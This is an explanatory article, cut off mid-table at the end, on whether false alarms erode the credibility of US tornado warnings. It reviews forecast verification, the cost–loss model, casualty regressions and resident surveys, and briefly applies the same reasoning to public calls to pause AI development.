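# Do false alarms cost warnings their credibility? Tornado evidence and calls to pause AI

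## What is a false alarm, and what can it cost beyond the wasted precaution?

A false alarm is a warning of an event that then does not happen. People waste effort on a precaution they turn out not to need, and those who took shelter for nothing may be slower to take shelter next time. Researchers call this weaker response to later warnings the false-alarm effect or, after Aesop's fable of the shepherd boy, the cry-wolf effect. Weather researchers in the United States have studied it for tornadoes in particular, since about three in four US tornado warnings end without a tornado. The same worry now applies to people who call for a pause in the development of artificial intelligence (AI), because they may be wrong and may want the same audience to listen again later.

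### Hits, misses and false alarms

Forecasters judge a set of warnings by sorting occasions into four categories, according to whether they warned and whether the event occurred. A hit is a warning followed by the event, a miss is an event without a warning, and a false alarm is a warning without an event. The fourth category is for occasions with neither a warning nor an event. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) call it "all clear" in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, and Stumpf (2015) calls it a "correct null".

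A very old set of forecasts shows how the counting works. In 1884 John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published forecasts of where tornadoes would and would not occur. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a worked example from an Australian weather research centre, sets out his results:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Finley forecast a tornado** | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
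| **Finley forecast no tornado** | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct silences) | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings not followed by an event. Finley forecast a tornado 100 times and was wrong 72 times, so his ratio was 72%. The probability of detection is the share of events that had a warning in advance. Finley correctly forecast 28 of 51 tornadoes, or 55%.

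The false alarm ratio is easy to confuse with the share of quiet occasions on which somebody issued a warning. For Finley that share was 72 out of 2,752, or under 3%. Statisticians usually call it the false alarm rate, but weather researchers often use that phrase for the ratio, as Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) do. Finley's ratio was much higher, at 72%, because tornadoes are rare. When quiet occasions far outnumber tornadoes, a forecaster can issue warnings on only a small share of the quiet occasions and still find that most of his warnings are false alarms.

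Because tornadoes are rare, accuracy is also a poor measure of forecasting skill. Finley's forecasts were right 96.6% of the time, counting those that correctly predicted no tornado. One of his critics pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time without warning anyone.

### How a US tornado warning works

The National Weather Service, the US government's forecasting agency, issues a tornado watch when tornadoes are possible and people should get ready. A watch usually covers many counties or even whole states. A tornado warning means that people should take cover at once. One of the agency's 122 local offices issues it for a much smaller area, about the size of a city or a small county. Until October 2007, forecasters warned whole counties. Since then, they have drawn an outline around the storm's likely track.

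The National Weather Service (2023) instructs its forecasters to issue a warning when they have a radar indication or a reliable report of "a tornado or developing tornado". Forecasters do not have to wait for a sighting, and some storms that look dangerous on radar never produce a tornado. A warning should last between 15 and 45 minutes. It reaches the public through television, radio, outdoor sirens, social media and telephones. Warnings are either issued or not, with no stated probability.

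The National Weather Service advises people under a tornado warning to go to an interior room on the lowest floor of a sturdy building and keep away from windows. It advises anyone in a mobile home, in a vehicle or outdoors to move to the nearest substantial shelter. For a family with a basement, the precaution takes perhaps half an hour. A family in a mobile home may have to drive somewhere else in a thunderstorm.

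After a tornado warning, the agency checks whether a tornado touched down inside the warned area while the warning was in force. If none did, the warning counts as a false alarm, even if a tornado formed just outside the area or a few minutes after the warning lapsed. People form their own impression of whether a warning was false, and it may differ from the agency's. Most people inside the area will see no tornado even when the warning is a hit, because a tornado crosses only part of it. Trainor and colleagues note that the agency has no mechanism for telling the public that a warning was false, or why, and does not actively publicise its average false alarm ratio.

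By the agency's count, the false alarm ratio has long been about three in four. Barnes and colleagues give 76% for 2003, Trainor and colleagues give 74% for the five years before they wrote, and *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), a survey study of the southeastern states, gives an average of 75%. The agency's current goals still allow a ratio of up to 71%, according to Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025) in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service*, a review for the Commerce Department's inspector general. The goals also include a probability of detection of at least 72% and an average lead time (the time between a warning and the tornado) of at least 13 minutes.

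The National Weather Service could reduce its false alarms without better radar if forecasters demanded stronger evidence before they warned, but they would then miss more tornadoes. Brooks and Correia (2018) found a similar pattern in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*. Forecasters warned in advance of 26% of tornadoes in 1986 and 70% in 2011. In 2012 they began issuing shorter warnings and, it appears, trying harder to avoid false alarms. The false alarm ratio fell, but from 2013 to 2016 only about half of all tornadoes had a warning in advance. When there was advance warning, it averaged 15.6 minutes from 2012 to 2016, down from 18.8 minutes over the previous 26 years.

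Bewley and colleagues report that, in the twelve fiscal years starting in 2011, the agency met its goal for false alarms nine times but missed its goals for detection and lead time every year. They could not establish why detection had declined. Drawing on Brooks and Correia, they suggest that forecasters became warier of false alarms after the tornadoes of spring 2011, including the one that struck Joplin, Missouri.

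The agency had once been more willing to accept false alarms in exchange for accuracy. When it was missing its false alarm target for fiscal 2005, its parent body, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), explained that with the technology of the day, greater accuracy brought more false alarms. NOAA added that emergency managers and media had described a higher ratio in surveys as "tolerable" if it came with longer lead times and better accuracy. But emergency managers and journalists use warnings professionally, so their answers are weak evidence of what households will tolerate.

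### When a false alarm is worth it

Deciding how many false alarms are too many requires comparing the cost of a precaution with the loss it prevents. Meteorologists have a standard method for this, the cost–loss model, which Roulston and Smith (2004) explain in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* using Aesop's fable. A boy guarding the village flock shouts that a wolf is near, and the villagers come running but find no wolf. After two or three such alarms a wolf does come, but nobody responds to the boy's shouts and the wolf destroys the flock. The traditional moral is that people do not believe liars even when they tell the truth. Roulston and Smith suppose that the boy was honest and ask when he should have shouted.

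Let C be the cost to the villagers of running up the hill, L the loss if a wolf attacks and nobody comes, and p the probability that there is a wolf. If the villagers respond, they incur C whether or not there is a wolf. If they stay at work, they lose L only if there is a wolf, so their expected loss is p × L. Responding is better on average when p × L is greater than C, which means when p is greater than C/L. This fraction is called the cost–loss ratio, and in this simple model it is also the warning threshold, the probability above which the boy should shout.

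Roulston and Smith put rough modern prices on the fable. Six villagers each lose an hour worth $10, so the cost of responding, C, is $60. The wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each, so the loss, L, is $600. The cost–loss ratio is 0.1, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%.

If the boy put the chance of a wolf at exactly 10% every time he shouted, and his estimates were sound, nine shouts in ten would be false. The villagers would spend $600 on ten runs up the hill, save $600 worth of sheep, and break even. In practice he would sometimes be surer than 10%, so 90% is the upper limit on his false alarm ratio. With a ratio of 75%, like that of tornado warnings, four runs would cost $240 and save $600 worth of sheep, leaving the village $360 better off.

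On this view, a false alarm need not be anybody's mistake. Roulston and Smith note that even perfect probability forecasts would produce false alarms, since events given a 25% chance should fail to happen three times out of four. The National Weather Service's *Verification* (2022), an instruction on scoring forecasts, accepts the same reasoning and says that deliberately over-forecasting a rare event, such as fog at an airport, may be justified when a miss would have serious consequences.

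A tornado warning's one-in-four chance refers to a tornado somewhere in the warned area, and the chance that it hits a particular house is much smaller. But half an hour in a basement is very little compared with a death, so the rule can give a household good reason to shelter at a probability far below one in four. People will value the half hour and the risk differently.

### When the villagers stop coming

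The rule assumes that people respond to every warning, but the villagers in the fable stopped responding. If the boy shouted falsely twice before the wolf came, his false alarm ratio was two in three. The villagers had already given up on him, although responding would still have been worthwhile at a ratio as high as 90%. Roulston and Smith therefore distinguish a prescriptive model of how people should respond from a descriptive one meant to capture how they do. They add a compliance rate, q, which is the chance that people act on a warning, and let it fall as false alarms become more common. This can raise the best threshold for warning well above C/L.

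The credibility cost of a false alarm is the expected loss from later warnings that people heed less because this one proved false. In the fable, a false alarm wastes $60 of the villagers' time. If it also makes them ignore one later shout when the wolf is real, they lose $600 in sheep but save the $60 run, a net loss of $540, or nine times what the false alarm wasted. If one more wolf is certain to come, the false alarm needs to raise the chance that they ignore the boy by only about 11 percentage points for its credibility cost to equal the wasted $60.

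Some loss of trust may be reasonable. Villagers who discover that the boy mistakes every fox for a wolf should trust his estimates less, and if the chance of a wolf when he shouts is really only 5%, they are right to stay at work. The harm comes when they also ignore shouts that are still worth answering.

Trainor and colleagues cite *Cry Wolf*, a 1984 book by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, for the claim that people who hear too many false warnings become complacent and stop protecting themselves. They report that many weather safety professionals believe this and therefore watch the false alarm ratio closely. Barnes and colleagues doubted in 2007 that it is true of tornadoes. The agency knows how many of its warnings were false each year, but Bewley and colleagues found that it has no data on how the public responds to its messages, so its records can't show whether false warnings make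 people less willing to take cover.

### Pause calls, and who has to act

A pause call is a public demand or recommendation that AI developers temporarily stop or slow some part of their work. In March 2023, for example, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, asked for a halt of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. The cost–loss terms apply loosely, with C as whatever the world gives up by delay and L as the harm a pause would avert. Someone who thinks the harm would be enormous can reasonably call for a pause while believing the harm is unlikely, just as the boy can reasonably shout at 10%. That person should expect to look wrong more often than not. If developers carry on and nothing terrible happens, opponents can cite the failed call against the next one, and a later call based on better evidence may be taken less seriously.

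In all these cases, the person who warns and the person who must act are different people. The villagers own the sheep and have to run up the hill, while the boy risks little except his reputation. Forecasters issue tornado warnings, and residents take shelter. People who call for a pause mostly do not run AI companies, and developers and governments would have to carry one out. The warner sets the threshold for warning, but the audience decides the response, q, which the warner can influence only through what he says and how often he turns out to be right.

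A plain yes-or-no warning causes trouble because members of its audience have different cost–loss ratios. Roulston and Smith argue that a forecaster who gives such a warning is making hidden assumptions about what the precaution costs his listeners, what they stand to lose, and how many false alarms they will tolerate. They would have forecasters publish probabilities and leave the decision to the people who bear its consequences. A demand for an AI pause that gives no probability of harm has the same weakness. A minister who thinks delay would be far more expensive than the person demanding it supposes needs to know how likely that person thinks the harm is.

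## Do more people die in tornadoes where warnings are more often false?

The National Weather Service keeps no data on who takes shelter, but it records every tornado warning and the number of people each tornado kills or injures. If false alarms make people slower to take cover, tornadoes should kill and injure more people in places where recent warnings have mostly been false. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found this pattern in US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004.

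The two economists estimated that a tornado would kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more in an area whose false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation measures how far values typically are from their average). They also estimated that the fall in the national ratio over the period reduced deaths by 4% to 11% and injuries by 4% to 13%.

### Which false alarms to count

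The false alarms that may have dulled people's response to a tornado happened earlier, and often in a neighbouring town, so the economists had to decide which past warnings to count for each tornado. A single national false-alarm ratio would not have worked, because every tornado in a given year would have had the same value, making the effect of false alarms hard to separate from other changes over time.

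In *The Socioeconomic Impact of Tornadoes*, a book chapter on the same years, Sutter and Simmons (2010) calculated, for each tornado, what share of warnings in the same state over the previous 12 months had been false. They repeated the analysis using the local forecast office's territory and the local television market, over both one and two years, and found a similar effect each time.

They then ran a regression on 20,605 tornadoes to estimate how much each of several factors matters with the others held fixed. The regression models the logarithm of a tornado's expected death toll as a sum of terms, one for each factor, so each factor multiplies the toll. The coefficient on the false alarm ratio was 0.784, and the ratio's standard deviation was 0.117, or about 12 percentage points. An increase of one standard deviation therefore multiplies the expected toll by e^(0.784 × 0.117), or 1.10,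 which is 10% more deaths. The same calculation for injuries gives 9%.

Both figures are just below the ranges from 2009, so the estimated size of the effect depends somewhat on the details of the model. The estimate for deaths is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the chapter's standard error, is about 1% to 19%.

The regression held many other factors constant, including the tornado's rating on the Fujita scale (which runs from F0, the weakest, to F5), the length of its path, and the hour, month and year. It also controlled for how much notice any warning gave and for features of the counties in the tornado's path, including population density, mobile homes, income, age and schooling. Some of these factors matter far more than false alarms do. Overnight tornadoes killed nearly two and a half times as many people as otherwise similar tornadoes in the early afternoon.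 Between 1985 and 2007, 43% of tornado deaths happened in mobile homes, which made up less than 8% of the country's housing in 2000.

### Are false alarms the cause?

Simmons and Sutter found that more people were hurt where warnings had often been false, and inferred that people there sheltered less. They did not observe what people did after warnings. Direct evidence on behaviour is less clear. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether residents took protective action.

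Places with many false alarms may also be more dangerous for other reasons. Cho and Kurdzo (2019), in *Weather Radar Network Benefit Model for Tornadoes*, note that the false-alarm ratio varies with time of day, population density and how often tornadoes occur. The 2010 regression controls for the most obvious rival explanations, which are time of day, density and mobile homes, but not for region or how often tornadoes strike. Simmons and Sutter (2011), in *Economic and Societal Impacts of Tornadoes*, list the Southeast as one of four main vulnerabilities, alongside mobile homes, night-time, and the autumn and winter months. If southeastern states also have more false alarms, the regression's estimate of the effect of false alarms could include the effect of whatever else makes the region deadly. Giving each state its own baseline would have tested this by comparing a state's years with many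 false alarms to its years with few.

A state can also have a low false-alarm ratio because it recently had many real tornadoes. Brooks and Correia cite earlier research showing that forecasters issue fewer false alarms on days with large outbreaks. People who saw a nearby town destroyed last spring may take cover quickly because they are frightened, whether or not they trust warnings more. The regression can't separate the effect of that fear from the effect of trust.

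Another weakness is that only 347 of the nearly 21,000 tornadoes in the data killed anyone, and 41 of those caused half of all the deaths. A few unusual storms can therefore distort the results, as they apparently did for lead time. Sutter and Simmons found that 6 to 10 minutes' notice halved deaths compared with no warning, but that 16 to 20 minutes' notice raised them by more than half. They suspect the second result is an anomaly produced by a few very deadly tornadoes that happened to have long warnings. One of these struck Saragosa, Texas, in 1987 and killed 30 people despite 22 minutes' notice. Many residents watched Spanish-language television networks, which did not broadcast the warning. The finding on false alarms is sturdier than the one on long lead times because injuries, which are much more common than deaths, were also higher where warnings were more often false.

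### Later tornadoes and the price of taking shelter

Cho and Kurdzo, who work at a radar laboratory, wanted to estimate the value of better weather radar. To do so, they made a new estimate of how false alarms affect casualties, counting deaths and injuries together, using tornadoes from 1998 to 2017. They repeated the analysis for the years since October 2007, when forecasters stopped warning whole counties. In both analyses, casualties were higher where the false alarm ratio was higher. The table converts the published coefficients into the effect of a ten-point rise in the ratio, for example from 70% to 80%.

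| Estimate | Tornadoes | Outcome | Increase per ten-point rise | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutter and Simmons | 1986–2004 | Deaths | 8% | 1% to 16% |
| Sutter and Simmons | 1986–2004 | Injuries | 7% | 2% to 13% |
| Cho and Kurdzo | 1998–2017 | Deaths and injuries | 6% | 3% to 9% |
| Cho and Kurdzo | October 2007–2017 | Deaths and injuries | 6% | 2% to 11% |

The later estimate shows that the pattern persisted after warnings became smaller, but it is weaker evidence of cause because Cho and Kurdzo controlled for fewer factors. They left out time of day and season, which their model of annual costs could not use, so the pattern might partly reflect places with many night-time storms having both more false alarms and more casualties. They also gave each place one average false-alarm ratio for the years before October 2007 and another for the years after. A tornado in 1999 was therefore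 matched with a ratio that partly reflected warnings issued after it.

Cho and Kurdzo also estimated the cost of time spent sheltering. They valued work time at the average wage of $26.90 an hour and personal time at a third of that, for an average of $11.28 an hour per person. Warnings lasted about 34 minutes on average, so each person who sheltered lost about $6.30. They assumed that 40% of people respond to a warning. They counted personal time as wasted only when no tornado came, reasoning that people who shelter from a nearby tornado will think the time well spent. The lost time came to $264 million a year, compared with $2,215 million for deaths and injuries, with each death valued at $10.8 million.

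Sutter and Simmons had estimated a much higher cost for warnings, about $3 billion a year. That was nearly two-thirds of their estimate of the total cost of tornadoes to the country, compared with $445 million for deaths. But they counted the time of every resident of a warned county, whether or not that person took shelter, and forecasters at the time warned much larger areas.

Based on Cho and Kurdzo's figures, cutting the false alarm ratio by one percentage point without missing more tornadoes would save about $4 million a year in sheltering time. It would also reduce casualties by about 0.6%, which is worth about $13 million. Lost credibility would therefore cost roughly three times as much as wasted sheltering time, provided that false alarms really do cause the extra casualties. Cho and Kurdzo assume a 40% response rate whatever the ratio, although they think people probably take shelter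 less often where false alarms are common.

### Trading false alarms for missed tornadoes

Simmons and Sutter found in 2009 that false alarms and lead time have opposite effects of about equal size on casualties. If forecasters warned on weaker evidence, more people would have time to take cover, which would save some lives. But a larger share of warnings would be false, and people would become a little less likely to act on any of them. Because the effects are about equal, they concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to avoid false alarms.

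Brooks and Correia estimated the tradeoff between detecting tornadoes and avoiding false alarms. They distinguish forecasters' skill at telling which storms will produce a tornado from the amount of evidence they demand before warning. With the skill forecasters had around 2008 to 2011, and a false alarm ratio near 75%, changing how much evidence they demand changes the probability of detection by about twice as many percentage points as it changes the false alarm ratio.

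Cho and Kurdzo estimate that a warning cuts a tornado's casualties by 55%. As a rough check, suppose forecasters demand less evidence before warning, so that detection rises from 60% to 70% and the false alarm ratio rises by five points. If every tornado were equally dangerous, the extra warnings would cut casualties by about 8% and the extra false alarms would add back about 3%, so on these assumptions forecasters should warn more often.

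But warning more often would mostly add warnings for weak tornadoes, which kill few people. Between 1998 and 2017, forecasters warned of at least 95% of tornadoes rated 3 or higher, but only about two-thirds of the weakest ones. If the tornadoes that gained a warning caused less than about a third of the average number of casualties, the benefit would disappear. The benefit therefore depends on which tornadoes forecasters are missing, and an overall detection rate does not show that.

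With better skill, forecasters could give more notice of tornadoes without raising more false alarms. Sutter and Simmons calculated that 46% of tornadoes from 2000 to 2004 came with five minutes' notice or less. Ideal notice for all of them would have cut deaths by a further 21%, but would also have led to more false alarms with the technology of the time. Cho and Kurdzo estimated that radars that scan a storm every minute, instead of every five minutes or so, would be worth $114 million a year, mainly because they would reduce false alarms. They caution that this estimate rests on a small experiment in which 30 forecasters worked through a few storms.

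### What happened after 2011

The tornadoes of spring 2011 persuaded many forecasters that false alarms were causing deaths. In 2017 The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that James Spann, a television weatherman in Birmingham, Alabama, had no doubt that false warnings had killed people. Almost 80% of warnings there had been false. After the Joplin tornado, the National Weather Service concluded that frequent sirens had left many residents complacent. Harold Brooks, who later helped measure the change in practice, called that finding a key reason for the new attention to false alarms.

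Brooks and Correia attribute the drop in detection from 2012 mainly to forecasters demanding more evidence before issuing a warning, since their skill appears to have stayed the same. The mix of weak and strong tornadoes barely changed and could explain less than a tenth of the drop. Warnings for severe thunderstorms, where forecasters were under no similar pressure, showed little or no change that year. Forecasters also shortened the usual tornado warning from 45 minutes to 30. The share of tornadoes warned only after touchdown rose to 12%, about 40% above the earlier trend.

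The official false alarm ratio fell from 73% in 2011 to 70% in 2015, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Over the same years, the detection rate fell from 75% to 58%, and average lead time from 15 minutes to 8. The official average counts a tornado without a warning as zero minutes, so much of the fall in lead time reflects missed tornadoes. For tornadoes that were warned in advance, lead time fell by only about three minutes.

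This looks like a poor trade, since detection fell by nearly six points for every point off the false alarm ratio, although comparing two single years exaggerates chance swings. The 2010 coefficient implies that a three-point fall in the ratio would reduce deaths by only about 2%. The change may also have caused few extra deaths, since most of the newly missed tornadoes were weak and Sutter and Simmons found no further benefit from more than about 15 minutes' notice.

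The official measures can't show whether the change saved lives. Sherburn, Nagele and Treadway (2024), in *Warning Performance Analytics through the Lens of a Tornado's Lifecycle*, point out that the agency's targets are the same regardless of a tornado's intensity. Bewley and colleagues count, in a typical year, about 1,170 tornadoes in the two weakest categories and 44 in the three strongest. They also found that NOAA has no official measure of progress in reducing tornado deaths.

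Forecasters still issue thousands of false alarms. In a presentation to emergency managers about the National Weather Service's work, Graham (2026) counted 3,014 tornado warnings in 2025, compared with about 2,300 a year on average in the decade after October 2007. The rise may simply reflect a busier year for storms. If the false alarm ratio was close to the agency's 71% ceiling, about 2,100 of the 2025 warnings were false.

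Better forecasting may eventually ease the trade-off. In 2025 the National Weather Service began trying out Warn-on-Forecast, a computer system that predicts how individual storms will develop. In March of that year, forecasters using it alerted first responders in Carter County, Missouri, more than two hours before a strong tornado, according to *2025 In a Flash* (2025), the annual report of the National Severe Storms Laboratory. That much notice could help emergency services and people who need to travel to a shelter, but a household with a basement may gain little.

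## Do people who have lived through false alarms stop taking shelter?

Casualty records list who was hurt in a tornado but not who took cover, so social scientists have asked residents what they did after a warning, with conflicting results. Trainor and colleagues found that residents were less likely to take shelter in counties where more warnings had been false. *Cry Wolf Effect?*, which used a larger survey, found no such pattern.

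### Interviews after 17 storms

Between June 2008 and July 2010, interviewers working for Trainor and colleagues telephoned households in places that had just had a tornado or a tornado warning. They completed 804 interviews about 17 events, finishing the calls within about a month of each. Fourteen of the events included a confirmed tornado, two were false alarms, and assessments of the other one conflicted.

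Interviewers asked people what, if anything, they had done to protect themselves. The researchers sorted the replies into three groups: doing nothing, looking for more information or protecting property, and sheltering. They compared the replies with each county's official false alarm ratio, averaged over three years. Their regression controlled for people's age, sex, race, past experience of tornadoes, trust in local forecasters, children at home and family emergency plans, as well as the number of recent tornadoes in the county.

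The regression estimates the odds of taking any protective action, meaning the chance that someone does so divided by the chance that they don't. The logarithm of these odds fell by 0.020 for each extra percentage point on the county's ratio. A ten-point rise, say from 70% to 80%, therefore corresponds to 18% lower odds, since e^(−0.020 × 10) is about 0.82. The 95% interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from 6% to 29% lower.

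The log-odds of sheltering fell more steeply, by 0.049 per point. A ten-point rise lowered the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing by 39% (interval 22% to 52%), and the odds of looking for information or protecting property by 24%.

A 39% fall in the odds amounts to a drop in sheltering of only about six percentage points. The published correlations between replies imply that about 37% of people sheltered, 47% looked for information or protected property, and 16% did nothing. From that starting point, a ten-point rise in the false alarm ratio would cut sheltering to about 31%. If sheltering prevents most casualties, that drop would increase casualties by roughly 9%, close to the 6% to 8% that researchers have estimated from casualty records. The two kinds of evidence may agree because false alarms reduce sheltering, or because both reflect the same hidden differences between places.

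Emergency plans mattered more than false alarms. People without a plan had 54% lower odds of taking any action, about the same gap as the one associated with a difference of nearly 40 percentage points in the false alarm ratio.

Trainor and colleagues believed they had the first direct quantitative evidence linking the false alarm ratio to protective behaviour, and they urged "significant caution" in interpreting it. Their survey's response rate was only 11%. Two-thirds of respondents were women and 31% were over 65, compared with 51% and 13% of the counties' population. People willing to spend half an hour talking about storms may also be readier to take shelter, though that would distort the overall rate of sheltering more than the differences between counties.

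The small number of places is a bigger problem. Everyone in a county has the same official ratio, so the 804 interviews cover at most 17 different ratios. The researchers describe no adjustment for this, and the correct intervals are probably wider than those above. Judging by the fit statistics, the model of whether people took any action also included only about 370 people, and the model of sheltering about 320, presumably because the others had left a question unanswered.

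### When the storm itself changes the ratio

Each county's false-alarm ratio covered three years, including the year of the storm that the interviewers asked about. This could make false alarms appear to reduce sheltering even if they don't. Suppose a county has had three false warnings and then receives a fourth warning for that storm. If a tornado touches down, the ratio is 75%, and if none does, it is 100%. People also have more reason to shelter when a tornado is on the ground, because they may see it on television or hear about it from a neighbour. A real tornado would therefore lower the ratio and increase sheltering, even if everyone had forgotten the three earlier warnings.

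The interviews covered very different storms. The 91 respondents in Riley County, Kansas, were interviewed shortly after a tornado rated 4 on the 0-to-5 scale, and the 51 in Denver shortly after a false alarm. The regression did not account for how strong each tornado was, how close it came to each household, or whether there was one at all.

Four of the storms came in 2008, and the warning records that the researchers list begin in October 2007. The ratios for the counties they hit therefore can't cover three full years, so a single storm could affect each ratio even more. Including the storm in the ratio probably makes the false-alarm effect look stronger than it is, but the published figures don't show by how much. Calculating each ratio only up to the day before the storm would have avoided the problem.

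### A larger survey in the Southeast

In the summer of 2016, a University of Maryland team surveyed 4,162 adults in 12 southeastern states through the four online surveys in *Cry Wolf Effect?*. Most US tornado deaths have occurred in the Southeast, and its frequent weak, short-lived tornadoes had raised concern that false alarms were making residents complacent. The team matched respondents by postal code to their county's warning record over the previous five years. On average, about 87% of the tornado warnings in a respondent's county had been false, and roughly three in ten respondents lived in a county where every warning had been false.

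The team asked people whether they had taken physical action after an alert, such as going to a safe place at home or collecting supplies. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were no less likely to say they had. A ten-point rise in the ratio was associated with 6% higher odds of acting in one pair of surveys and 3% higher odds in the other, and both estimates are compatible with no effect.

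This survey included enough people to rule out a large effect. The 95% intervals, calculated from the published standard errors, exclude a fall in the odds of more than about 3% in one pair of surveys and 6% in the other. The telephone interviews had suggested a fall of 18%, with a lower bound of 6%, so the two results barely overlap. Since the interviews covered only 17 places, the southeastern survey deserves more weight on whether false alarms stop people from responding at all.

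It is less helpful on sheltering. The team counted collecting supplies as action, and it included responses to tornado watches, when people are only asked to get ready. If false alarms led someone who once went straight to the basement to fetch a torch and wait instead, the survey would record no change. The Southeast also has few counties with low false alarm ratios. If people lose most of their confidence as the ratio climbs from 40% to 70%, an effect could appear in a national sample but not in the Southeast.

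The Maryland team also asked people to rate how common false alarms were, on a scale from 0 to 100. For every ten points higher the rating, people's odds of having acted were about 8% higher. But according to the summary in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Jauernic and Van Den Broeke (2017), who surveyed 640 undergraduates at a Nebraska university, found that students who thought false alarms were more common were less likely to seek shelter.

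Cause and effect may be reversed in the southeastern result. People who took shelter from a tornado that never came are likely to remember the false alarm, while people who ignored the siren may not have noticed that the alarm was false. In that case, acting on warnings would make false alarms seem more common.

When the team asked people why they had not acted, 1,341 said they had not believed the storm was a threat, 868 said a previous experience had indicated they were not in danger, and only 459 said they had not believed the alert was accurate. The previous experiences may or may not have been false alarms. People could choose several reasons, so the groups overlap.

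Liu, Egnoto and Lim (2019), in *How Mobile Home Residents Understand and Respond to Tornado Warnings*, note that researchers have paid little attention to how people in mobile homes respond. The nearly 1,000 mobile home residents in the southeastern survey thought false alarms were slightly less common than people in fixed homes did, and were less inclined to second-guess future warnings. They were also about as likely to have acted on an alert. If lost credibility explained the high death toll in mobile homes, these residents should have been more dismissive of warnings than other people.

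### Why people think false alarms are rare

Southeastern respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at 39 out of 100 on average, although about 87% of the warnings in their counties had been false. Ratings were no higher in counties with higher false alarm ratios (the correlation was about 0.01). In the telephone interviews, 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area as 1 or 2 out of 10, although most areas had an official ratio above 50%. The Nebraska students' average estimate was 45%.

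Much of this gap may arise because the interviewers and the Maryland team asked how frequent false alarms were. If a county gets few warnings, false alarms can be infrequent even when most warnings are false. The average southeastern respondent lived in a county with about 12.6 tornado warnings in five years. If 87% of them were false, the county had roughly two false alarms a year, which many people would call rare.

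Individual households also have little chance to observe the official false alarm ratio. Suppose that when a tornado touches down in a warned area, one household in twenty sees it or finds damage nearby. With a ratio of 75%, a household would see a tornado or find damage nearby after 1.25% of its warnings. If forecasters cut the ratio to 65%, that share would rise to 1.75%. Almost every warning would still seem false, and people would learn about the improvement only if they followed news from the rest of the county.

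Trainor and colleagues mostly interviewed people whose county had just had a tornado, and they suggest this may have made false alarms seem rarer.

Many people in the southeastern survey may have been guessing when they rated how common false alarms were. Those who rated tornado alerts as more accurate should have rated false alarms as less common, but the two ratings were practically unrelated. The false alarm ratings also bunched at the low, middle and high points of the scale.

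### What people mean by a false alarm

People also differ over what counts as a false alarm. When Trainor and colleagues asked respondents to describe one, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then did not happen, such as a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35% described a warning without good cause, which some attributed to a spotter's mistake and others to forecasters lying. About 7% described siren tests or malfunctions, and 2% thought there was no such thing as a false alarm. The rest did not know or gave too little detail to classify.

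Many people therefore care whether the forecaster was at fault, which the official false alarm ratio does not measure. Villagers who run up the hill and find fresh wolf tracks have less reason to doubt the boy than villagers who find him laughing, though both have had a false alarm. Residents of a county with a high official ratio could still consider their forecasters careful.

Barnes and colleagues made a related criticism in 2007, arguing that the official scoring gives forecasters no credit for near misses. They proposed replacing the simple division into hits and false alarms with a scale running from falsely warned to perfectly warned. A resident of the warned area who saw a tornado touch down a mile outside it would probably think the warning was good, and might shelter sooner next time.

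It is unclear how much these definitions matter in practice. Trainor and colleagues expected that people who thought of false alarms as unjustified would report more of them. The simple correlation fit that expectation, but the regression suggested the opposite. People's definitions also did not predict whether they had taken protective action.

### Can the ratio matter if people misjudge it?

In the telephone interviews, a county's official false alarm ratio predicted whether people took action. But the ratio did not predict how common people thought false alarms were, and those impressions did not predict whether they took action. Trainor and colleagues concluded that parts of the causal explanation were missing.

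People might respond to false alarms without keeping count. A father who has taken his family to the basement several times for nothing may move more slowly the next time, even if he does not know what share of warnings were false. He may also copy neighbours who have stopped taking shelter, or listen to a local broadcaster who has begun to sound sceptical. His estimate of how often false alarms happen would not necessarily reflect any of this.

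The link may instead have come from the choice of storms and the way the researchers calculated the ratio. Those choices probably explain much of the link, because no similar pattern appeared in the much larger southeastern survey. But a small real effect is still plausible, because there is separate evidence that perceived errors reduce trust.

### Trust after false alarms and missed tornadoes

*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) reports a large regional survey in which people who thought the warning system less accurate trusted the National Weather Service less. Those with less trust were also less likely to choose protective action in response to a hypothetical tornado warning.

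The researchers then matched the answers against the agency's records of warnings and tornadoes. They found that people's perceptions of accuracy partly reflected what had happened in their area, along with their knowledge and demographic characteristics. This conflicts with the southeastern survey, which found no detectable connection between people's perceptions and their county's record.

For a record of errors to change what people do, it has to affect their perceptions, those perceptions have to affect their trust, and trust has to affect their behaviour. Each of these links is weak. If each had a correlation of 0.3 and nothing else connected the record to behaviour, the correlation between the record and behaviour would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or just under 0.03. Researchers could easily miss an effect of that size in a survey of a few thousand people.

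Ripberger and colleagues also found that missed tornadoes, like false alarms, reduced trust. The stricter standard that forecasters adopted after 2011 cut detection far more than it cut false alarms. If a missed tornado damages trust at least as much as a false alarm does, the stricter standard could have reduced the credibility it was partly meant to protect.

### Actions, memories and intentions

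None of these researchers watched people take shelter. They relied on what people said they had done or would do, and the studies differ in how they measured both false alarms and the response:

| Source | Measure of false alarms | Measure of response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainor and colleagues | Official county ratio | Action in a storm within the past month or so | Less sheltering where the ratio was higher |
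| Trainor and colleagues | People's own rating | Action in a storm within the past month or so | No clear link |
| *Cry Wolf Effect?* | Official county ratio | Remembered action after an alert | No clear link |
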